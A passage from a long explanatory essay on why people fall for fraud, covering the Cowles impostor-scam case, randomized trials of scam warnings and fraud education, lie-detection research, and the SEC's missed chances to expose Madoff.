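| Whether he was really a CIA agent | He sent a photograph of a badge |

Her knowledge of scams may even have reassured her. Fox News quotes her as writing, "If it was a scam, I couldn't see the angle." Nobody had yet asked her for money, told her to buy cryptocurrency or asked her to click on anything, and the callers had encouraged her not to share her banking information. She was looking for the usual warning signs, but the callers had delayed the most important one, the request for money.

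The columnist's Social Security number was probably the detail that convinced her most, according to *Finance columnist goes viral after admitting to being scammed out of $50,000* (Clark, 2024). The police later told her that criminals can find or buy such information online. The answer about the phone number was also false. The FTC warns that scammers can make any name or number appear on a caller ID, including a government agency's. Kiplinger reports that after her article appeared, Lina Khan, then FTC chair, wrote that nobody from the agency will ever give out a badge number, ask how much money someone has in the bank or transfer them to a CIA agent.

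Cowles knew about saving, taxes and investing, but the facts she needed were about caller ID and how federal agencies behave. She found the FTC's real number but, instead of calling it, let the man call her from what appeared to be that number. When she suspected the number was faked, she asked only him about it. Her online searches turned up nothing to confirm his story, but she stayed on the phone.

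Cowles became certain that the callers were lying only after they had the money. When she phoned to arrange an appointment about a new Social Security number, a woman told her that the agent was busy and would call in the morning. Cowles told the woman that they had all been lying.

### How ready answers remove doubts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a good answer does to a doubt:

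odds that the caller is genuine after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if genuine) ÷ P(evidence if fraudulent)

Cowles saw no trace of the purchases in her Amazon account, which should have counted heavily against the caller. But the caller explained this in one sentence, saying that the buyer had used a separate business account, and Cowles couldn't easily disprove it during the call. If the explanation were true, she would see no trace of the purchases whether the caller was honest or not. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so their absence would no longer count against the caller.

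The call from the FTC's number did more damage, because a false statement about telephones made it look like strong proof that the man was genuine. Suppose she had thought there was a 20 percent chance that he was, or odds of 1 to 4. If only one fraudster in 50 could fake the number, seeing it on her phone would raise the odds to 50 to 4, or about 93 percent. In fact almost any fraudster can fake it, so seeing it should have left the chance at about 20 percent.

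Answers like these should make a story harder to believe, because every extra claim makes the whole story less likely to be true. Suppose a story needs five independent explanations, each with an even chance of being true in a genuine case. The chance that all five are true is only about 3 percent. Someone who hears the whole story at once may notice how much they would have to believe. But Cowles heard it piece by piece over several hours, and each answer had to settle only her latest doubt. In a passage that Deseret News quotes, Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies coerced confessions, told her that people who want compliance proceed by small steps that lead "farther and farther from what you know to be true".

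Questions catch out fraudsters who haven't prepared, but a practiced fraudster has heard the obvious ones many times. Like Cowles, the woman in Gallup's report who received a call about her missing cats got a perfect answer to everything she asked. An expert may ask better questions than other people, but this helps only if the fraudster can't answer them convincingly or the expert can check the answers elsewhere.

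### Refusing to engage and asking an outsider

People who never respond to a fraudster don't have to resist the fraudster's persuasion. In the Better Business Bureau survey used in *Exposed to Scams*, about 61 percent of the people who kept their money had never engaged with the fraudster.

Knowledge can help people refuse a scam, but they may only need to recognize it, not analyze it. According to FINRA, one-third of the people who didn't engage already knew about the type of scam. The other two-thirds presumably refused for other reasons, such as a general habit of ignoring strangers. Recognition may not take much skill, since the Office of Fair Trading report found that fairly crude word-counting could identify scam messages with reasonable accuracy. But recognition works best on familiar scams, and the Exeter researchers warned that a creative new one would probably be disproportionately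 successful.

People also lose little by refusing to engage with unexpected contact. If Amazon or a bank really has a problem to report, the customer can hang up and find it by logging in to their account. Military Consumer, a US government advice site, recommends doing this when someone calls about a suspicious Amazon purchase. It also recommends getting a free credit report to look for unfamiliar accounts. A report could have shown Cowles whether anyone had taken out loans or credit cards in her name, but not whether the claim about the 22 bank accounts was true, because US credit reports don't list checking or savings accounts.

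Once people are talking to a fraudster, an outsider may be their best protection. *How A Personal Finance Expert Fell For A Financial Scam* (Paskalides, 2024) describes an interview in which Cowles argues that most people who avoid losing money do so because "they were interrupted by someone else who snapped them out of it", not because they were smarter or noticed a red flag. This can't be true of everyone who escapes, since most of those in the Better Business Bureau survey never engaged. It is more plausible for people several hours into a call.

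An outsider can spot the fraud without knowing more than the target, because they haven't spent the afternoon being frightened, they hear the whole story at once, and they can make their own calls. In the case of the missing cats, the husband phoned the city police. Cowles didn't ask her brother or her best friend, though both were lawyers.

One of the callers' first orders was to tell nobody, including her husband, the police or a lawyer. The supposed FTC investigator suggested that her husband might be behind the identity theft, and the supposed CIA agent said that if she contacted a lawyer, she would be considered uncooperative and agents would raid her home. Fraudsters presumably isolate their victims because outsiders often ruin their plans. The demand for secrecy is also a useful warning sign. As Military Consumer puts it, "No one legitimate will tell you to keep it a secret." A person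 can apply that rule without knowing whether anything else in the story is true.

The evidence that outside advice prevents losses is fairly limited. It comes mostly from interviews, victims' own accounts and surveys of people who reported a scam. People who ask a friend may already have stronger doubts than those who don't, so they might have kept their money anyway. FINRA sensibly recommends talking to someone with no stake in the outcome, but surveys can't show how many losses this prevents.

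Asking for help can also go wrong if the fraudster controls its source. AARP describes a woman named Strange who received a similar call about Amazon and money laundering. She hung up, but later worried that someone really had got into her account, so she searched Google for Amazon's fraud department and called a number that appeared. The number was fake, and the man who answered repeated the money laundering charges, added worse ones and transferred her to another supposed FTC officer.

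## What warnings and training change

Warnings are easier to test than financial literacy because researchers can choose at random who gets a warning, but not who has years of investing experience. The warned and unwarned groups then start out alike in wealth, exposure and willingness to report a loss. If fewer of the warned people later go along with a fraudster, the warning is probably the reason. Several such experiments have found that warnings work, so the claim that they protect people very little is too strong. But the benefits are often modest or short-lived, and some warnings have made no measurable difference.

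### Phone calls to people on fraudsters' lists

In an early experiment that AARP published in 2003, volunteers reached 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. They randomly either warned each person about telemarketing fraud or asked about television shows. Within five days, each person got another call with a fraudulent sales pitch. The warning significantly reduced susceptibility, according to Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda's *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (2024). The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) reports that people who came up with their own plan for getting off the phone were less responsive to the later pitch, but telling people to picture the caller as someone in a black ski mask at the door asking for money didn't help.

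Scheibe and colleagues ran a larger version in 2014 with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers warned some of them about the scam the researchers planned to imitate, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer phoned them with the mock scam. The caller said that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that, for a $279 fee, the caller's company would help them apply. The caller asked them only to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number at once.

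Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that people were less likely to accept a scam offer without reservation if they had been warned about either the same scam or a different one. Those warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different scam more often voiced doubts but still agreed to take the package. The second response is weaker protection, because the fraudster gets another chance to persuade them once the package arrives. Still, it shows that a warning about one scam can at least make people suspicious of another.

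The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. One would expect the more relevant warning to last at least as long. The FTC review mentions that people may remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. Someone who hears about a different scam may take away only the gist, that strangers on the phone lie about money. The difference could also be due to chance, because splitting participants among three messages and two delays left only about 150 people in each group.

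### A three-minute lesson on investment fraud

Past victims may be unusually willing to listen to a warning. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) instead tested a short lesson on 1,976 adults from a representative US panel. A third watched a three-minute video, a third read the same material as text, and a third got no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques: promising enormous returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts to make the target feel obliged.

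Participants then read two fraudulent investment pitches and a legitimate one copied from a large brokerage firm. They rated their willingness to invest from 1 to 10. They also showed how likely they thought five outcomes were, from losing most or all of their money to making a lot, by distributing 20 balls among the outcomes.

| | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest in the frauds | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
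| Willingness to invest in the legitimate offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Perceived chance of losing money in the frauds | 28.8% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Perceived chance of losing money in the legitimate offer | 32.4% | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Without a lesson, people liked the frauds slightly better than the real investment and thought them safer. The lesson reversed both judgments. It also made people a little warier of the real investment, but the text version lowered their willingness to invest in it by only about a quarter as much as it did for the frauds, and the video version by about 15 percent as much. Most of the effect therefore came from people getting better at telling the frauds from the real investment, rather than becoming more suspicious of both.

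This was an easy test, though, because participants judged the pitches minutes after learning which techniques to look for and had no money at stake. Some may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Six months later, Burke and colleagues tested 1,780 of the same people. Those who had seen the lesson once were no better at spotting frauds than people who had never seen it. Half of the people in the lesson groups had received a reminder after three months, in whichever format they hadn't yet seen. These people were 10 percent less willing to invest in the frauds than the group with no lesson (about 5.2 against 5.8), a gap roughly a quarter as large as the one right after the first lesson. They were no less willing than anyone else to invest in the legitimate offers.

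The researchers credit the reminder, but the people who got one had also seen the material more recently, three months before the test instead of six. No group had just one lesson three months before the test, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of repetition from that of a shorter delay. The difference hardly matters for training programs, since either explanation is a reason to teach the material again.

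In a shorter account, Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) report that 53 percent of the reminded group answered all five questions about investment fraud correctly, compared with 43 percent of people who had no lesson. Even so, at six months, people in every group were still more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers.

The lesson helped financially literate people most. Among those with higher literacy, the reminded group was 14 percent less willing to invest in the frauds than the group with no lesson. Among those with low literacy, the average fell from 5.7 to 5.3, but the effect was not significant. The text alone may have backfired for less literate people. Six months later, those given only the text thought they were less likely to lose money in the frauds than similar people who had no lesson.

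Financially literate people who had no lesson were no more cautious than others, with an average willingness of 5.9 compared with 5.7. In this experiment, financial literacy gave people little protection by itself but made them better able to use a lesson about fraud. If that is generally true, a survey that compares literate people with others without asking about training could easily find that literacy makes no difference.

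Practice may teach people more than explanation. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes a study in which more than 1,000 people took one of four online training programs about impostor scams. Only the program that asked them to judge simulated scam emails worked. Some companies use a similar method, sending staff fake phishing emails and showing a training message to anyone who clicks. Judging an email is easier in one way than dealing with a caller, who can respond to a person's doubts.

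### Letters to people who had already paid

Choosing not to invest in an imaginary oil well is weak evidence that someone would refuse to mail a real check to a fraudster. A trial with the US Postal Inspection Service gave much better evidence, because the researchers could see whether people sent fraudsters more money.

When postal inspectors identify an address where mail fraudsters collect payments, they hold the envelopes sent there and eventually return them to the senders, normally with a return-to-sender sticker and no explanation. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) used the return addresses on this unopened mail to find recent victims. The inspectors estimate that 60 to 70 percent of people who mail a payment to such a scam later pay again. The Postal Inspection Service had spent more than $50 million over ten years on consumer fraud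 protection, including billboards and a television series, but lacked the capacity to test systematically whether any of it worked.

The team randomly assigned addresses to one of three groups. The first group got one letter from the Postal Inspection Service, which told people they had paid a mail scam, warned that they might be the target of more, and explained how to recognize them. The second group got the same letter and five further "Fraud Fighter" mailings, two weeks apart. The third group got neither. For four months after the first mailing, inspectors watched for new payments from the same addresses.

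*A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the single letter reduced repeat payments by 8.6 percent and the full series by 22.4 percent. The published trial, *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,253 addresses and reports that the full series reduced repeat payments by five percentage points (p = 0.029). Together these figures imply that about 22 percent of households with no intervention paid again within four months, compared with about 17 percent of those that got the series. The series would have to reach about 20 households to stop one from paying again, and more than three-quarters of the households that would have paid again without it still did.

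The effect of the six pieces of mail is modest but valuable, given how little they cost to send. The evidence for the single letter is much weaker. Its 8.6 percent reduction is only about two percentage points, a gap that chance alone would often produce if the three groups were of similar size.

The trial provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts. The last mailing went out about ten weeks after the first, so the warnings kept arriving for more than half of the monitoring period. People may have behaved differently because they had learned something, or because they often had a recent reminder at hand when a prize letter arrived. The inspectors could also count only payments mailed to addresses already under watch. A household that switched to paying a fraudster by phone would look like a success, though there is no obvious reason the mailings would cause that switch.

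Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, recommend further research on whether the method works for scams by phone, text or social media, and for people who have never paid a fraudster. The second question is especially important because most of the public can easily dismiss a warning as meant for other people, which is harder for someone who has just learned that their own check went to a criminal. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited in the FTC review, 83 percent said that others were more likely to be scammed than they were.

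### Remembering a warning without using it

Several smaller studies in the FTC review found no lasting benefit. In one study, people who attended an information security tutorial were no better at spotting phishing emails six months later than they had been before. In another, the benefits of security awareness training disappeared within a month.

Bullée and colleagues (2016) found an even faster decline. They gave people a leaflet about technical support scams, in which a caller pretends to be fixing a computer problem. Two weeks later, the researchers staged such a scam, and people who had received the leaflet did no better than people who hadn't. The leaflet recipients also had an ID holder with another warning on it, yet more than half complied when the staged scam required them to enter a number from the back of that ID.

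Forgetting can't fully explain why warnings fail, because they can also fail when there is no delay between the warning and the request. In an experiment by Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), a friendly researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal information, including their bank account number. Some people's questionnaires had a warning at the top of every page never to share personal data or bank information. These people were not significantly less likely to give their account number than people whose questionnaire had no warning.

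The respondents were in no danger, because the person with the clipboard was a researcher. But they couldn't have known that, and a criminal could just as easily pose as a researcher in a shopping center. They probably trusted the friendly person in front of them and assumed the warning was about somebody else.

*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a warning helps only when people are thinking carefully. The researchers invented a psychological phenomenon, the "black background effect", so that no participant could already know about it. Some participants read in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Half read it carefully, and half read it while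 doing arithmetic problems. The analysis covered 162 people.

Participants rated how manipulative the advertiser was on a scale from 1 to 7. The warning raised the average rating from 4.20 to 5.01 among careful readers, but only from 4.35 to 4.47 among distracted readers, which was not a significant change. Careful readers were also less interested in buying the water if they had seen the warning, while distracted readers were about equally interested either way.

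Nearly all the warned participants (76 of 79) later recognized the term "black background effect", and about two-thirds recalled that they should watch out for it. Recalling this afterwards was unrelated to how manipulative they thought the advertisement was. However, distracted readers were less likely to say they had thought of the warning *while* reading, which fits the elaboration likelihood model. Someone can therefore do well on a test after a training course and still not think of the material during a frightening phone call, although the distraction in the study was doing sums, which is milder than a threat of arrest.

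Careful thought helps people apply a warning even when the warning is false. The black background effect doesn't exist, so the careful readers in the experiment became suspicious of an ordinary advertisement because of a false clue.

Daiku and colleagues designed the study to explain a Japanese police survey in which 70.7 percent of scam victims already knew about the method the scammers used. The researchers take this to mean that forewarning failed for most victims. It does show that knowing about a scam isn't enough, but like the IIT Madras findings, the figure covers only victims, so it can't show whether the knowledge helped. Another figure is more informative: 67.4 percent of the victims said they hadn't considered that they might be dealing with a scam, which suggests that many knew about the method but didn't connect it with the call they were on.

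### A bank's message to its customers

Public campaigns mostly send cheap messages to very large numbers of people. Jensen and colleagues describe an Australian and New Zealand campaign that distributed 2,600 posters and 282,000 flyers in a month and also used radio and television appearances. Its evaluators concluded that it raised awareness of fraud and increased reporting, but they had little evidence on whether it prevented fraud.

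Jensen and colleagues had better data on a message from Spar Nord, a large Danish bank. In late September 2020 the bank used its online portal to warn customers over 40 that criminals were phoning people and pretending to be from the bank, the tax authorities or the police. It told customers to hang up and phone the bank if a caller asked for a social security number or login code. The researchers compared 247 customers who were defrauded in the six months before or after the message with a random sample of 1,200 other customers. They checked whether fraud fell among people who got the message relative to people who didn't, and whether customers just over 40 were less likely to be defrauded than those just under 40.

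The study found no significant effect of the bank's warning in either direction. After the message went out, the share of fraud victims rose more among customers over 40 than among younger ones. The lack of a significant effect can't be because the message was irrelevant, since about 60 percent of the fraud cases in the data were phone calls to get login details or similar credentials, the same kind of fraud the bank had warned about.

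The data can't rule out a modest benefit, however. The comparison around the age of 40 included only 37 fraud cases, so only a very large effect would have stood out. The study also doesn't show how many customers opened the message. If one customer in ten read it, a warning that halved the risk for its readers would cut fraud by only 5 percent overall. A note in a banking portal is much easier to miss than the lesson put in front of participants in the experiment by Burke and colleagues, or the letters the Postal Inspection Service sent to people at home about a payment they had made.

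Jensen and colleagues also found that customers with a partner were less likely to be defrauded, in all but one of the models that compared fraud before and after the message. They suggest these customers may talk to their partner before paying, which fits the accounts of victims whom an outsider interrupted.

### Warnings at the moment of payment

A bank or payment company can also show a warning just as the customer is about to send money. The customer doesn't have to remember anything, but by then the fraudster may have spent hours or weeks gaining their trust.

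Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, tested such warnings on Alipay, the largest payment platform in China. When Alipay's software flags a transaction as risky, it shows a pop-up that users can dismiss to continue paying. For two months, most users saw the standard pop-up, which was titled "Beware of Fraud" and listed common scams. A randomly chosen group instead read that the current transaction was "highly likely to be deceptive" and that the money would be hard to recover. Another randomly chosen group saw the title "You may be scammed", a description of a scam in which fraudsters ask people to complete a series of tasks or buy virtual goods, and advice to verify the order before paying.

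| Warning | Users | Frauds per 10,000 warnings | Safe payments completed per 10,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beware of Fraud" (standard) | about 4 million | 24 | 9,458 |
| "Highly likely to be deceptive" | 43,015 | 13 | 9,036 |
| "You may be scammed" | 153,470 | 17 | 9,086 |

The two new warnings cut fraud by 46 and 29 percent compared with the standard one. Wen and colleagues report larger improvements, of 62 and 46 percent, but these don't match the case rates they give. Even the smaller figures are impressive for a change of wording, and the trial measured real fraud. Every group saw a warning, so the trial can't show whether the standard pop-up reduced fraud.

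Compared with the standard warning, the "highly likely to be deceptive" wording stopped 11 more frauds per 10,000 warnings, but also 422 more safe payments, nearly 40 for each fraud. Yet it was much more likely to stop a given fraud than a given safe payment. It stopped nearly half of the users who would have completed a fraudulent payment despite the standard warning, and fewer than one in twenty of those who would have completed a safe one. Most people could apparently tell whether the warning fitted their situation once they paid attention to it. Some of the abandoned payments may only have been delayed while the user checked.

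These figures help explain why customers override warnings. About 95 percent of the standard pop-ups appeared on safe payments that the user went on to complete. A customer who had dismissed every warning would nearly always have been right, and would have learned to click through the next one. The FTC review found strong evidence that people become used to warnings and comply with them less over time. This can happen even with a new warning if it resembles ones they have seen elsewhere.

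Better software would help, but false alarms would still outnumber real ones. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's system flags 90 percent of fraudulent payments and only 2 percent of honest ones. Of 100,000 payments, it would flag 90 frauds and about 2,000 honest payments, so only about 4 percent of flagged payments would be fraudulent. Most customers who received a warning would be right to think their payment was fine. The sensible response is a quick check that the fraudster can't influence, such as calling the bank on the number printed on the card. Customers are less likely to make that check if the warning offers only a choice between continuing and canceling.

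### When the fraudster explains the warning

Wen and colleagues also interviewed 17 fraud victims aged 18 to 25, all educated to undergraduate level or above. Nine had seen a warning from the payment platform, and six of the 17 had skipped it. Others wondered why it had appeared, but four came up with their own explanation and two asked the scammer. The victims said they had taken the warning for a bug or a general notice that wasn't aimed at them, since they didn't believe they were being scammed.

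Fraudsters can prepare people to think this way. The FTC review cites interviews with people who paid scammers in gift cards. They had seen warning signs in the shops, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs. If a caller predicts a fraud notice and says it appears on every large transfer, its appearance confirms the caller's story. This explanation works because it is often true of general warnings, but it is harder to give for a notice that appears only on a few suspicious payments.

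A "specific" warning can therefore either describe a particular scam or tell people that something is wrong with what they are doing right now. On Alipay, the pop-up that described a task scam did no better than the one that simply called the current transaction deceptive, and possibly a little worse. The letter in the postal trial also addressed people's own actions, telling them that they had sent money to a fraudster. The Danish message described the right kind of scam but went to every customer over 40 who used the portal. These warnings differed in many other ways, including length and timing, so the comparison is only suggestive. According to the FTC review, no study has directly tested whether specific or general warnings work better. Scheibe and colleagues compared warnings about two particular scams, which is a different question.

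Impersonation also makes warnings difficult, because the fraudster may claim to be whoever issued them. A fraud expert at the Danish bank told Jensen and colleagues that "there is something weird about the police or a bank promoting that message", referring to advice not to trust callers who say they are from the police or a bank. Advice to hang up and call a known number avoids this problem, since it works even if the customer can't tell who is genuine.

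Simple rules may also give a fraudster less to exploit. The FTC review suggests phrasing them as true statements, such as that the government will never tell anyone to buy gift cards, partly because older adults in one experiment heard false claims repeatedly and later remembered them as true. Like the rule about secrecy, the gift card rule works only if people still trust it when a caller says their case is an exception.

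Burke and colleagues used fixed investment pitches, so no fraudster could argue with a reader who had just learned what to look for. On Alipay, the new warnings prevented many losses even though fraudsters could respond to users' doubts. But the trial lasted only two months. Over a longer period, users might have grown as used to the new wording as to the old, and fraudsters would have had time to work out what to tell people about it.

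## How well professionals detect deception and fraud

Most people in the studies so far were ordinary consumers. Police officers, judges, auditors and financial regulators are closer to an oracle's gatekeeper, because they expect deception and spotting it is part of their job. They might be better than other people at telling from someone's words and manner whether that person is lying. They might also be better at checking a claim against evidence that the person making it doesn't control.

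### Judging whether a speaker is lying

Psychologists usually test lie detection by showing people short statements, some true and some false, and asking which are true. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 papers and other documents, in which 24,483 people made such judgments without special equipment or training. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 speakers, who talked for a little under a minute. On average, people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

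People recognized 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Their judgments are therefore weak evidence of whether a statement is true. If one statement in ten is a lie and an average judge calls a statement a lie, the chance that it is one rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent (0.1 × 0.47 ÷ (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39)). If the judge calls it true, the chance falls to about 9 percent.

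Professionals are no better than other people at detecting lies. In 19 studies where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts were 0.025 standard deviations less accurate, a trivial difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.11 standard deviations worse to 0.06 better, so any real advantage must be very small. Bond and DePaulo counted as experts anyone whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials, job interviewers and auditors. People in one of these occupations could be good at detecting lies even though experts on average show no advantage.

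When Bond and DePaulo compared results across all the studies, experts were right 54.5 percent of the time and non-experts 53.3 percent, but the gap nearly disappeared after they adjusted for differences between the experiments. The experts were also more suspicious, calling 52 percent of statements true, compared with 56 percent for non-experts. Greater suspicion catches more liars but also leads to more false accusations.

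Aamodt and Custer reached the same conclusion in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), which covered 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens. Accuracy was not significantly related to experience, education or confidence, so an investigator's certainty that someone is lying is a poor guide to whether they are. The two analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so they are not fully independent.

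In Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual scores, the people best at detecting lies were right about 75 percent of the time, which was no better than the luckiest guessers would have done, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

Professionals seem to struggle mainly because lying leaves few visible traces. Researchers have examined 158 behaviors that might give liars away, and most have no link with lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four further meta-analyses, tested whether people look for the wrong signs or the signs themselves are weak, and found mostly that the signs are weak. If that is right, teaching professionals what to look for in a speaker's behavior can't help much.

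### High stakes, good questions and outside evidence

Critics of these experiments point out that participants often have little reason to care whether anyone believes them. A criminal facing prison might be more nervous and so easier to catch. Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, and lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers were more motivated. But across all the studies, motivation made no clear difference to accuracy, though it made people look less honest whether or not they were lying. Researchers have also studied murderers' lies and deceit during criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for high-stakes lies is still within a few points of 50 percent.

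Fraudsters also have time to prepare, which many liars in experiments lack. In 15 studies that varied preparation, people found planned lies harder to detect than unplanned ones.

A better objection is that participants in the experiments must judge each statement on the spot, with no time to gather more information. Bond and DePaulo accept this limitation and cite a 2002 study in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behavior at the time. The discovery usually took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people.

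Investigators can detect deception much better when they have evidence and use it well. In an experiment that Maria Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect about whom they had some evidence. Half had learned to ask for the suspect's full account before revealing what they knew, so that a liar might contradict the evidence without realizing it. These trainees judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others. However, each group contained only 41 trainees, and the suspects were volunteers playing a part.

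The trained interviewers had arranged the interview so that they could compare what the suspect said with what they already knew. They hadn't become better at reading faces. The untrained interviewers did about as well as people who have no evidence, perhaps because a suspect who knows the evidence can adjust the story to fit it.

### What the SEC asked Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme worth tens of billions of dollars. Many of his investors had put their money into "feeder funds", which passed it on to him. He claimed to buy a few dozen large American stocks and use options to limit both gains and losses, but he was inventing the trades.

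Starting in 1992, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business, and it conducted three examinations and two investigations. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), by the SEC's inspector general, summarizes what went wrong. Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people, and found no evidence that financial or personal connections with Madoff had influenced the SEC's work. SEC staff repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions, but they either dropped the matter or accepted his explanations, even implausible ones.

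In 2005, Madoff told SEC examiners first that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, and then that he had "closer to 15". One examiner wondered in his notes who could be on the other side of Madoff's huge options trades. The team dropped the question after Madoff said he had stopped using options in early 2004. But trade confirmations from Madoff's firm, which the team obtained during the examination, showed options trades in 2005. These details come from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

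Independent records could have settled whether the trades were real. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the securities that American financial firms hold, and NASD collected data on trades. SEC staff came close to using such records several times:

| Inquiry | Independent source | What the SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
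| 2004 examination | NASD | Drafted a letter asking for trade data but never sent it |
| 2005 examination | Barclays, which Madoff said handled his trades in London | Learned that his account had no recent transactions, but didn't follow up |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on a date they had asked about, but went no further |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

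Madoff expected to be caught in May 2006, when he testified to the SEC and gave the staff his Depository Trust Company (DTC) account number. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal. He assumed the staff would call DTC the following Monday, but nobody did.

To find out what a call might have revealed, consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General compared DTC's records with the documents that Madoff's firm had produced for one feeder fund. According to those documents, the fund supposedly owned 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on January 26, 2005. That was almost 400 times the 90,200 shares in those companies that DTC's records showed for all of the firm's business combined.

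The consultants knew that Madoff was a fraud, which made it easier to choose a revealing test. On some days the fund's entire portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which are harder to trace because foreign institutions can also hold them. Madoff might also have said that the shares were in Europe, but the examiners could have checked that claim, and they should have doubted it because the European market for American shares was so small.

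The SEC Office of Inspector General also faults examiners for failing to interpret Madoff's agitation, secrecy and anger when they asked for documents, and suggests they needed training in reading such behavior. Research on lie detection gives little reason to expect such training would have helped, since honest executives can also lose their temper with examiners. The examiners would have done better to note which documents Madoff didn't want to hand over and get the same information elsewhere.

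Personal impressions may also have hurt the SEC's dealings with Harry Markopolos, the financial analyst who repeatedly warned it about Madoff. An SEC branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and wouldn't pick up a thick folder of his evidence, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. The evidence would have been a better guide than a personal impression, whether the branch chief thought Markopolos was lying or only disliked him.

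### How Markopolos tested the numbers

Markopolos worked for an investment firm that wanted to compete with Madoff. In late 1999, his colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He started with a one-page marketing document that described the strategy and listed its monthly returns. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes and had proved it mathematically in less than four hours. He did this in several steps:

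1. **The strategy itself.** Markopolos had managed a somewhat similar product, which often lagged behind the market. By his estimate, Madoff's version should have struggled to make any money at all after fees.
2. **The losing months.** Madoff reported losses in only three of 87 months, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell in 28.
3. **The link with the market.** A fund that owns large American stocks should rise and fall partly with them, even if options soften the movements. Markopolos expected a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.6 with the S&P 500, but found one of only 0.06.
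4. **The number of options.** Markopolos looked up the published figures for the index options that Madoff claimed to trade. There weren't enough of them in existence for the strategy.

The first three steps gave him good reasons for suspicion. Even if Madoff's fund had about a 16 percent chance of losing money each month, half the index's rate, the chance of three or fewer losses in 87 months would be only about 1 in 5,000, assuming the months were independent. But with thousands of investment funds, one may occasionally be that lucky, and a manager may also have a real skill that outsiders don't understand. The options figures are stronger evidence, because neither luck nor skill could let Madoff trade options that didn't exist.

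Madoff could still claim to trade options privately instead of on an exchange. In 2004 the SEC found emails in which employees of another investment firm had concluded that he couldn't be trading on an exchange, where the volume was too small, or privately, where nobody could plausibly take the other side of such large trades. Like Markopolos, the employees asked what else would have to be true if Madoff's explanation were true.

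Markopolos was right that Madoff was committing fraud but didn't know at first what kind. In 2000 he thought Madoff might be running a Ponzi scheme or making real profits illegally by trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. He ruled out the second explanation only after his colleagues learned how much money Madoff was managing. By 2005 he was telling the SEC that a Ponzi scheme was "highly likely".

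Markopolos never met Madoff. Of his three main collaborators, only the journalist Michael Ocrant did, according to the record of the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009). Markopolos tested Madoff's claims rather than treating them as evidence that the business was real. He also asked two other specialists to check his calculations.

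His account has some weaknesses as evidence about experts in general. Markopolos gave it after Madoff had confessed, and the times he gives are from memory, although he sent his first written warning to the SEC in May 2000. He is also famous because he was right. One member of the House committee said the SEC reports receiving tens of thousands of complaints, and some presumably come from equally confident people who are wrong. The SEC needed a way to tell good complaints from bad ones, and a call to DTC would have done that no matter who made the accusation.

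Others besides Markopolos saw the problem. Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked into Madoff and decided not to invest because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. These firms had less information than the SEC, because only regulators and the organizations that process trades could get the detailed trading records.

### Trusting people who trusted Madoff

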